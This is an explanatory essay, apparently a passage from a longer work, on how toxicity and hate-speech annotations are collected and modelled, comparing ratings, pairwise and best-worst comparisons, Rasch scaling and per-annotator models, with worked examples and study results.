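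The index measures whether the ratings split into two sides, but not how far apart those sides are. The ratings 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 also get 0.64, although their variance is only 1, compared with 4 for the first example. The formula counts "slightly toxic" as a low grade, along with "not at all toxic", so it can put two annotators who both consider a comment toxic on opposite sides.

The networks could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but they predicted an index of only about 0.4 for the most polarised ones. Zhang and Çöltekin's explanations are that such comments are rare in the training data, that a couple of careless annotators can make a comment look polarised, and that some of the opposition depends on who the annotators are, which can't be determined from the text.

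### The case for asking only yes or no

A site might therefore reasonably ask its annotators only whether a comment is toxic. Yes-or-no labels require fewer annotators, at least for clear cases, where five are enough, compared with about thirty to distinguish grades half a point apart. They may also lose less information than one would expect. In Zhang and Çöltekin's tests, a network trained on two classes ranked toxicity comments by disagreement almost as well as the networks trained on all five grades (0.290 against 0.308 at best). It was much worse at predicting the size of the variance, with a mean squared error of 2.2 instead of 1.0.

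Two-way labels are also sometimes more consistent. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment, showing annotators the previous post changed about a third of the vote shares but only one in twenty toxic-or-not labels. Some of that stability is only apparent, because a two-way label stays the same unless the vote share crosses the cutoff between toxic and non-toxic.

A site also has to decide whether to keep or remove each comment, and people don't always want a comment removed when they consider it toxic. When Kumar and colleagues' participants rated a comment at least slightly toxic, they said they would not want to see it themselves only 37% of the time, and in 70% of those cases they also thought that nobody should see it. They therefore wanted it hidden from everyone in only about a quarter of the cases where they saw some toxicity. A site that needs removal decisions would do better to show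 annotators the rule and ask whether the comment should be removed than to infer the answer from toxicity ratings.

Yes-or-no labels aren't enough when a site has to decide which comments to review first or what penalty to give. A moderator with a thousand flagged comments wants to read the threats before the name-calling, but all thousand have the same "toxic" label. A second yes-or-no question, such as whether the comment threatens someone, would often be enough, and nobody would have to decide how much rudeness equals one threat. Researchers who collect grades can merge them into two classes later, but the merged labels can't be turned back into grades. It therefore makes sense to publish each annotator's original answer, even when the first study to use the data needs only two classes.

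## Does comparing comments work better than rating them?

Comparing comments seems to produce a more repeatable order than rating them, but annotators have to read more. When annotators only choose which of two comments is worse, they don't need to agree on where one grade ends and the next begins. They can still disagree about what makes a comment toxic, and a site can't decide which comments to remove from the order alone. Comparisons are therefore most useful for ranking comments that people already consider toxic.

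### What a comparison removes

Annotators who disagree about where "very toxic" begins can still agree that "People like you should be driven out of town" is worse than "Did you even read the report, you clown?"

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, explain this with a simple model of how people judge. An annotator first notices features of a comment, such as rudeness or threat, and gives each a personal weight. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths of the features and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the annotator perceives a toxicity of

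θ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

An annotator giving a yes-or-no label judges whether a comment's toxicity (θ) is above a personal threshold. That threshold doesn't matter when the annotator compares two comments, because they only judge which has the higher θ.

Annotators who compare comments can still disagree because they weight features of toxicity differently. Suppose "You stupid, useless idiot" scores 8 for rudeness and 0 for threat, while "I know which train you take home" scores 0 for rudeness and 6 for threat. An annotator who weights the two features equally finds the insult worse, by 8 to 6. One who gives threats double weight finds the threat worse, by 12 to 8. Comparing comments also adds a new difficulty, because people can't reliably order two that seem almost equally bad.

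Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated annotators who judge this way. Under most conditions, comparisons classified items more accurately than majority votes did. This is weaker evidence than a test with real annotators, who may not judge as the model assumes.

### From picks to scores

A collection of N comments contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 18 million for 6,000 comments. Nobody can compare them all, so researchers collect some comparisons and calculate scores from them. One method is the Elo system, which chess players use for their rankings. If comments A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that an annotator finds A worse is

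P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1,700 and B 1,500, P is 0.76. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, and B's rating changes by the opposite amount. With K set to 32, A gains about 8 points if the annotator picks it and loses about 24 if not, so surprising answers change the ratings more. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as N log N, far more slowly than the number of pairs.

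Best-worst scaling gets more out of each answer. An annotator sees four comments and picks the most and the least offensive:

- A: "People like you should be driven out of town."
- B: "Did you even read the report, you clown?"
- C: "What a silly article."
- D: "Thanks, that helped."

If the annotator picks A as the most offensive and D as the least, A is worse than B, C and D, and both B and C are worse than D. Two picks have settled five of the six pairs, leaving only B and C unordered. Other annotators judge the same four, and each comment also appears in other sets of four. Its score is then

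score = share of judgements that picked it as most offensive − share that picked it as least offensive

If annotators judge a comment 48 times, picking it as most offensive 24 times and as least offensive 6 times, its score is 24/48 − 6/48, or 0.375. Scores range from −1 to 1.

### Ruddit

Hada and colleagues used best-worst scaling to create Ruddit, a dataset of 6,000 English Reddit comments. Half came from forums on particular topics, a quarter from a debating forum and a quarter from random forums. They favoured comments with negative or emotionally charged words, to include more offensive ones. They made 12,000 sets of four comments, with each comment in eight sets, and had six annotators judge each set, which gives the 48 judgements per comment. They received 95,255 annotations from 725 Americans. Six per set would be 72,000, and the rest may include work that they rejected and had redone.

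The usual agreement statistics don't suit comparisons, because annotators should disagree about comments that are almost equally offensive. Hada and colleagues measured split-half reliability instead. They randomly divided the annotations for each set into two halves, calculated every comment's score from each half, and correlated the two lists of scores. Over 100 random divisions, the average correlation was 0.88. The full scores should be more reliable, because they use twice as many judgements. A standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), gives an estimated reliability of about 0.94 for the full scores.

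The researchers then trained three models to predict the scores from the text: BERT, a version of it called HateBERT that had learned from banned Reddit forums, and an older type of neural network, a BiLSTM. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Comments | HateBERT | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| All, with identity words replaced | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.824 |
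| Without swear words (5,132 comments) | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Scores from −0.5 to 0.5 (5,151 comments) | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.659 |

Replacing words such as "gay" and "muslim" made almost no difference, so the models evidently didn't depend on them. The lower correlations in the last two rows look worse than they are, because correlations tend to fall when scores cover a narrower range. HateBERT's average squared error was slightly smaller in those rows than on the full dataset. However, the models had few examples of the worst abuse to learn from. Only 25 comments fell in the top tenth of the score range, partly because Reddit's moderators had already removed comments that broke the rules.

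Split-half reliability also misses errors caused by which comments are grouped together. Both halves contain the same sets of four, so a comment grouped by chance with very offensive ones gets too low a score in both. If annotators always agreed, the reliability would be a perfect 1. But a comment in the middle of the ranking would still be the most offensive in one set out of eight on average, and the least offensive in another, depending only on the other three comments. Over eight sets, this chance variation would give its score a standard error of √(0.25/8), or 0.18. The effect in Ruddit is probably smaller. A model given only the comment can't predict this variation, and HateBERT's typical error from all causes was 0.16.

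### Tests against rating scales

The best-known test of best-worst scaling concerned sentiment rather than toxicity. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. They collected equal numbers of answers using best-worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong" (0.79 against 0.17). When people rated the same term twice, they changed their rating 37% of the time.

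Best-worst scaling needed only three answers per term to match the reliability of ten ratings. But each answer requires reading four terms, so three answers mean reading 12 terms, compared with ten for the ratings. The difference hardly matters for single words, but Ruddit's comments can be almost 150 words long, and annotators had to read each one 48 times in total. The same amount of reading could have produced 48 separate ratings per comment, more than the 31 or so needed to distinguish grades half a point apart.

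Kiritchenko and Mohammad's reliability figures also favour best-worst scaling because, as in Ruddit, both halves contained the same sets, while an item's rating doesn't depend on which other items appear beside it. The final scores from the two methods correlated at 0.93, which is lower than the reliability of either, so the methods differ in some way that neither reliability figure measures.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons of image captions were not significantly faster than direct ratings, and attributed this to the extra reading that comparisons require. But participants found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous.

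Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, tested the methods on hate speech. Crowd workers labelled 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways: as hateful or not, on a five-point scale, and by best-worst scaling. The researchers turned the scale ratings and best-worst scores into yes-or-no labels at several thresholds, and trained a simple classifier on each set of labels:

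| Labels | Threshold | Tweets counted as hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | – | 16% | 0.627 |
| Rating scale (best result) | −1 | 10% | 0.594 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0 | 45% | 0.644 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.25 | 26% | 0.635 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.5 | 13% | 0.601 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 4% | 0.518 |

Poletto and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling is slightly better than the other methods, but its advantage depends on the threshold. Its best result comes from a threshold that labels nearly half of the tweets as hateful, which gave the classifier far more hateful examples to learn from. At a threshold of 0.5, where the share of hateful tweets is closest to the share in the yes-or-no labels, best-worst scaling did worse than the yes-or-no labels. The researchers also tested each classifier on the same kind of label it was trained on, so the results show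 which labels are easiest to predict rather than which are right. Best-worst scaling took the most time and money. Poletto and colleagues add that an earlier study of German hate speech, *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* (Wojatzki, Horsmann and colleagues, 2018), did not find the same advantage for ranking.

### Jigsaw's severity contest

Jigsaw switched to comparisons for a Kaggle contest that ran in 2021 and 2022. Contestants had to score about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages by severity. Jigsaw's contest description says that people set different standards for toxicity and that taking a majority vote discards meaningful information. Jigsaw calls choosing the more toxic of two comments "a much easier task". Professional annotators made these choices according to their own ideas of toxicity.

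Annotators often disagreed about a pair. According to the rules reproduced in JarvisLabs' *Build a Toxic Comment Classifier with RoBERTa and PyTorch Lightning*, the contest counted each of roughly 200,000 individual choices separately instead of taking the majority answer for each pair. For each choice, a model got 1 if its scores put the pair in the same order as the annotator did and 0 if not, and its final result was the average. If two annotators found A worse and one found B worse, a model that scored A higher got 1, 1 and 0.

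This rule puts a ceiling on the results. If annotators are unanimous about half of the pairs and split two to one over the other half, a model that always follows the majority agrees with

½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 83.3%

of the choices. No ranking can do better. The ceiling can be lower still, because majorities sometimes go round in a circle. Imagine three annotators who rank three comments, from worst to mildest, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three find A worse than B, two find B worse than C, and two find C worse than A. Following the majority on every pair would match 67% of the choices, but any single ranking matches at most 56%.

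The highest score a model can actually reach depends on how often the annotators disagreed. maze508 (2022), in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* describes an entry that came 40th out of 2,302, although none of its individual models scored much above 70% on the practice pairs. A simple model based on word counts scored 68%. These scores may be so low and so close together because the annotators disagreed, but Jigsaw also supplied no training data, so contestants had to find their own.

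It is also hard to tell when an annotator made a mistake. The annotators were supposed to use their own idea of toxicity, and they had to choose one comment even if both seemed equally bad. A choice that goes against the majority may therefore reflect a different opinion or a random pick between two similarly toxic comments.

### Tournaments judged by language models

Language models can make comparisons more cheaply than people. Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, had GPT-4o-mini compare texts in pairs and used Elo to turn its picks into scores. The model only had to answer "A" or "B", which they hoped would make it less likely to refuse to deal with harmful text. They compared this with asking the model directly whether a text was harmful:

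| Texts | Direct question | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, hate speech | 78% | 86% |
| Workplace emails, half with an added microaggression | 73% | 81% |

An improvement of eight percentage points on both datasets is encouraging, but the use of comparisons may not explain all of it. The tournament produced graded scores that the researchers could apply a threshold to, while the direct question produced only a verdict. Claude Haiku also agreed better with human labels when researchers asked it for a rating and flagged a fixed share of comments. A fairer test would compare the tournament with ratings from the same model. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) uses such a design for replies to hate speech. It converts each model's ratings into "A", "B" or "tie" and checks them against experts' judgements of the same pairs.

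Both of Akben and Satko's datasets have yes-or-no labels, so the results don't show whether the tournament puts harmful texts in the right order of severity. The default approach to pairwise comparison also becomes prohibitively expensive, even with language models, according to *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which ranks texts by how biased they are.

### An order without a threshold

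Best-worst scores rank comments by offensiveness, but they don't show where a site should start removing them, because each judgement only identifies the most and least offensive of the comments shown. If all the comments appear equally often, their scores average 0, whether the collection consists of recipe tips or death threats. A score of 0.375 means that a comment is more offensive than most others in its collection, but all of them may be harmless.

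Many of Ruddit's scores measure friendliness rather than toxicity. When none of the four comments was offensive, annotators were told to pick the most negative or least supportive one. "My apologies for missing that in your post. Carry on." scored −0.583, and a comment praising handwritten letters scored −0.196. That gap is as large as many gaps between offensive comments, but it doesn't matter to a moderator.

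To find a threshold, a site could ask people whether comments at various points in the ranking should be removed. If everyone agreed, 13 well-chosen questions would be enough to find the boundary among 6,000 comments, because each answer would halve the remaining range. But people disagree about where the boundary is, which is the disagreement that comparisons were meant to avoid. With a ranking, the site can deal with it once instead of separately for every comment.

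Comparisons also waste annotators' effort when toxic comments are rare. Jigsaw warns that people often choose at random when both comments are harmless. If 0.9% of comments are attacks, as on Wikipedia, 96% of random sets of four contain no attacks, and only about one set in 2,100 contains two or more. Almost all the annotators' work would go into ordering harmless comments instead of showing which attacks are worst. Asking first whether each comment is toxic, then comparing only the toxic ones, would take less work.

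### What an average can hide

A comment can get a reliable score even when annotators disagree strongly about it. If half of the annotators always pick a comment as the most offensive of four and the other half always pick it as the least offensive, it scores 0, the same as a comment that nobody ever picks. The divided comment's score is also reproducible, because two random halves of the annotators will each contain about the same number of people from both groups. High split-half reliability shows that another sample of similar annotators would produce similar scores, but it doesn't show that they would agree with each other.

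Such camps are plausible where people's opinions affect what they find offensive. In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, women and men judged 400 statements about women. They judged the extreme cases consistently, but how hateful they found a statement was strongly related to whether they agreed with it. Two people with opposite opinions could therefore rank the less extreme statements differently, even if they compared the statements instead of rating them.

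Hada and colleagues acknowledge that their scores represent what most of their annotators thought, and that other people may find the same comments more or less offensive. They published the individual annotations, so others can look for groups of annotators with opposing views. Narimanzadeh and colleagues say their method assumes that opinions cluster around a single meaningful average. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) argues that a one-dimensional scale can't compare judgements that depend on the person. It proposes placing combinations of an item and a person on several scales, so the same comment can have a different position for each reader.

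## Can disagreement be modelled instead of averaged away?

Researchers can model disagreement between annotators in two main ways. They can estimate how severe each comment is while correcting for how strict each annotator is, or predict how opinion will divide, sometimes down to each annotator's answer. Both approaches keep information that a majority vote discards. A site still has to decide whose opinion to follow, and models of individual annotators need far more answers from each person than most datasets contain.

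### Correcting for strictness

Suppose one annotator calls 15 of 20 comments hateful and another calls 5 of 20 hateful. If they judged different comments, the first may be stricter or may just have had worse comments. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and attainment tests, separates these explanations by estimating the comments and the annotators together. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, apply it to hate speech with this equation:

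log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator gives a comment label k rather than the next lower label, k − 1. The symbols on the right are:

- θ, the comment's position on the scale. More hateful comments have a higher θ.
- δ, the difficulty of the question. It is high for a question about genocide, because few comments call for that.
- α, the annotator's reluctance to give high labels. A strict annotator, who readily condemns comments, has a low α.
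- τ_k, the extra difficulty of reaching label k from the label below it.

If a comment has θ = 1 and both δ and τ are 0, an annotator with α = −1 has log-odds of 2 of choosing the higher label, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. For an annotator with α = 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. The two will give different labels half the time, although each applies a steady standard, and a majority vote would then count one of them as wrong.

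Researchers can estimate α only if annotators have judged some of the same comments. On any shared comment, the log-odds of these two annotators differ by 2 whatever θ is, so the comment's severity cancels out. Without shared comments, adding 1 to an annotator's α and 1 to the θ of every comment that person judged would leave all the predictions unchanged, so researchers couldn't tell a lenient annotator from a milder batch of comments.

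### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues built their dataset around this requirement. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 American crowd workers. Each worker labelled 26 comments. Twenty came from the main collection, in which every comment went to four people. The other six came from a small reference set that ranges from supportive to genocidal speech, and each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. These overlaps link everyone into a single network, in which any two points are at most six steps apart.

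Annotators answered ten questions about each comment that mentioned an identity group. The table gives the estimated difficulty of seven of them. The last column applies the equation to a comment with θ = 1 and an annotator with α = 0, again with τ set to 0:

| Question | Difficulty (δ) | Chance of the higher label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 | 97% |
| Disrespect | −2.26 | 96% |
| Insult | −0.94 | 87% |
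| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 60% |
| Hate speech, yes or no | 0.86 | 53% |
| Call for violence | 2.22 | 23% |
| Call for mass killing | 3.11 | 11% |

The other three questions were whether the comment humiliated the group, called it inferior, or attacked or defended it. The order of difficulty matches what the researchers expected, which is some evidence that the questions measure what they were meant to.

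The comment scores have a reliability of 0.94, which means that, under the model, 94% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between comments and 6% is estimation error. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.06, so the typical error is 2.06 × √0.06, or 0.5 points. In the reference set, an example of hostility scored 1.18 and an example of dehumanisation scored 1.51. Two ordinary comments with those scores, each judged by four people, would be too close to tell apart.

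The 0.94 is probably too high. The model assumes that answers are independent once it has allowed for the comment, the question and the annotator. But someone who misses a joke is likely to get several of the ten answers wrong. Kennedy and colleagues expect a more elaborate model to give a more accurate figure. They also excluded almost a third of the annotators, including people whose answers were too random or too uniform to fit the model. Many were probably careless, but others may have had a coherent idea of hate speech that differed from most people's, and excluding them makes the model look better than it is.

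The annotators agreed poorly by the usual measures. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, report an alpha below 0.5 for every question. Alpha rose when they merged grades (for example, reducing the five answers about violence to two), which suggests that people didn't use the middle grades consistently. The scores can still have a reliability of 0.94 because alpha compares single answers, while a comment's score combines up to 40 answers and removes differences in annotators' strictness. Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators don't need to agree with each other as long as each one is consistent.

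The scale also offers a rare check on how well vote share measures severity. The share of annotators who called a comment hate speech had a correlation of only 0.60 with the comment's score, so it accounts for 36% of the variation in scores. Part of the remaining variation is chance, since most comments had only four annotators, but many comments with the same vote share evidently differ in severity.

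Kennedy and colleagues also trained models to predict the hate speech scores from the text. The best, a version of RoBERTa, predicted the answer to each question and then converted the answers into a score. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual scores, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score and 0.42 for Jigsaw's identity attack score. The comparison favours RoBERTa, because it had learned from 28,571 comments in the same corpus and Jigsaw built its toxicity score to measure something else. For example, a cake recipe and a kind remark about bisexual people should both get a toxicity score near 0, but the hate speech scale places the kind remark well below neutral.

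### Do annotators differ only in strictness?

The equation gives each annotator a single α for all comments. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on the same corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They estimated α twice for each of 4,276 annotators, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. If annotators differed only in strictness, the two estimates would match apart from chance.

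For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving a higher label were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people, which would raise a 50% chance of the higher label to 59%. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, which would lower a 50% chance to 49%. Differences were also associated with annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not with their income or education.

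The effect on a comment's score is modest. Even replacing four white annotators with four Black ones would move the score by less than 0.4 points, given differences of this size, and the typical error is already 0.5. But averaging over thousands of comments reduces random errors without removing this shift, so a researcher comparing hostility towards two groups would get a slightly different answer from a different pool of annotators.

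*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) challenges another part of the model, the assumption that each question has the same difficulty for everyone. Its annotators rated hate speech on several questions, and their patterns of answers differed by age and personality. However, the statistical test was strict, and a group can fail it merely because its answers are noisier. The result therefore doesn't establish that older and younger people understood the questions differently.

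### Is severity a single scale?

In a Rasch model, a comment's score depends only on the total of its ratings, provided the same people answered the same questions. Two points for humiliation therefore count as much as one point for violence and one for genocide. A crude joke about a group and a politely worded call to kill its members could get the same score. The polite comment's odd pattern of answers would show that it fits the model badly, but a moderator who saw only the score wouldn't see that pattern.

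How much this matters depends on how often such comments occur. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the answers to all ten questions were correlated to some extent, and each question fitted the single scale acceptably. The questions about violence and genocide correlated only weakly with the others, partly because so few comments call for either.

A single scale can also fail because annotators rank comments differently. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people each judge whether 3,000 Italian comments about immigration were racist. The strictest applied the label 1,575 times and the most lenient 379 times. Like the Rasch model, their model gives each annotator a personal threshold, but it can also sort annotators into groups with separate scales. It sorted the ten into groups of six and four, whose scales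 had a correlation of 0.60. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the two groups would put about 30% of random pairs of comments in opposite orders, and correcting for strictness would not change that.

The comments that divided the groups tended to contain political terms and personal opinions about the news, while both groups recognised openly offensive stereotypes as racist. This fits the idea that people judge blatant abuse on a shared scale but differ when hostility is mixed with political argument. But the study had only ten annotators, and they had similar backgrounds. The model also had to place each annotator in exactly one group, and the researchers compared it only with another model that had separate scales. They didn't report how much worse a single scale would have fitted.

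### Predicting how opinion divides

A model can predict disagreement between annotators instead of correcting for it. The simplest method is to train a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label. This improved Wulczyn and colleagues' models. When annotators give grades, the model predicts the share who chose each grade, and training has to penalise the difference between the predicted and actual shares.

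Suppose everyone rates a comment 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two models each predict that 60% of people will choose 1, but one assigns the remaining 40% to grade 2 and the other assigns it to grade 4. The usual penalty is −log 0.6 for both, although the second prediction is much worse. The earth mover's distance is a penalty that multiplies each misplaced share by the number of grades it has to move, so it is 0.4 for the first model and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the second.

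This refinement has made little difference in practice. Zhang and Çöltekin predicted the variance in toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey about equally well with this penalty and with one that ignores the order of the grades.

A predicted distribution also leaves out who disagrees. If half of all readers object to each of two comments, the same people may object to both, or conservatives may object to one and liberals to the other. Removing both comments would satisfy the same half of readers both times in the first case, and a different half each time in the second.

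### Predicting each annotator's answer

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, preserve who disagrees by giving a model a separate output for each annotator. One of their datasets contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. In their main design, BERT turns a post into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator uses them to predict that person's label. The model is penalised only for its predictions of labels that people gave, so BERT learns from everyone's labels while each small layer learns only from its own annotator's.

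This might work better than majority labels because individuals can be more consistent than majorities. Suppose half of the annotators always find a certain phrase hateful and the other half never do. If three random annotators judge each post, the majority label for the phrase depends on which three were picked, so a model can't learn to predict it from the text, but a model with a separate output for each annotator can learn every annotator's answer.

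Davani and colleagues tested the idea on the Gab posts and on six emotions in Reddit comments. They combined the outputs by majority vote and compared the result with the original majority labels. In all seven tasks, the vote did as well as or better than a model trained on those labels. This comparison tests the outputs together, so it doesn't show how accurately each one predicts its annotator's labels. When the outputs split evenly, the annotators were more likely to have disagreed, and the split tracked their disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

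In 2025, the organisers of a research competition on learning with disagreements scored entrants on predicting both the spread of answers and each annotator's own answer. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so the results don't apply directly to toxicity.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual answers, a site can decide whose answers to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the site's operators specify a jury by giving seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would judge the new comment and averages their verdicts. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

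Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, people who have been targets of abuse would rate a comment 3 on average and other people would rate it 1. A jury of ten would give it 1.4 with two seats for former targets and 2.2 with six. A site that removes comments rated 2 or higher would keep the comment under the first jury and remove it under the second. In a field trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but the trial can't establish that the new verdicts were better, because the method is meant for cases where people disagree about the right verdict.

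### Too few answers from each person

Models of individual annotators need many labels per person. A personal layer like Davani and colleagues' has about 1,500 weights to learn, because it connects each of BERT's 768 numbers to two possible answers. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, but Kumar and colleagues' participants rated only 20 comments each.

Even a person's strictness is hard to estimate from so little data. If an annotator gives n yes-or-no answers to comments whose severity is already known, the standard error of α is at least 2/√n, which is 0.45 for 20 answers. If the annotator's true chance of calling a comment toxic is 50%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 29% to 71%. The ten questions per comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus help, because 26 comments can yield up to 260 answers, though these are not fully independent.

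Researchers with a fixed budget therefore face a trade-off. A hundred thousand labels could come from 20 people who judge 5,000 comments each, or from 5,000 people who judge 20 each. With the small group, researchers can model each person's judgments accurately, but those people may not resemble a site's readers. The large group can represent the readers, but 20 labels reveal little about any one person's judgments.

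*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) offers a compromise between majority labels and individual models: it groups annotators by how often they agree and models each group. It reports better results than either approach, with less computation. But researchers can measure agreement only between people who have rated the same comments. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, each participant had comments in common with at most 80 of the other 17,279, so most pairs could not be compared.

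Demographic groups are easier to form, but they can lead to stereotyping. A model with few answers from a particular woman may base its predictions on how women in the dataset tend to answer. In Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, demographic information improved predictions no more than random groups did. Sachdeva and colleagues also found that sensitivity varied widely within each racial group. Some Black annotators were more sensitive to comments about white people, some white annotators were more sensitive to comments about Black people, and most individuals showed no statistically significant leaning. A jury with four seats for Black annotators may therefore reach a different verdict depending on which four people the system draws. Repeating the draw makes the final verdict stable but averages over those differences.

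### Whose view decides?

Kennedy and colleagues describe their scores as free of the annotators' bias, but this is true only of differences between annotators. If everyone in the pool failed to recognise a certain kind of insult, the model would score such comments as mild, because it can't distinguish a lenient pool from harmless comments. More than 80% of the pool was white, and nearly half had studied at graduate level. The scale roughly reflects the standard of the average person in this pool, and a site with different readers might want a different standard.

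The models with separate outputs leave open the same decision about whose judgments count. If all 18 outputs vote, a minority is outvoted, as it would have been in the original labels. Giving the minority's outputs more weight protects it but reduces the influence of the others. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that annotators from a majority group lack the experience of people targeted by hate speech, and that projects should train these annotators to be as sensitive as members of the targeted group. They also reject sensitivity that serves white supremacy. Their statistics don't distinguish between the two kinds of sensitivity, so the researchers have to rely on their own values to prefer one over the other.

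Letting each reader set a personal filter avoids part of the problem, because a model can predict what that reader would find toxic. It doesn't help with removal, since a comment is either removed for everyone or left up for everyone. If a jury makes that decision, users can at least read and dispute the written allocation of its seats.
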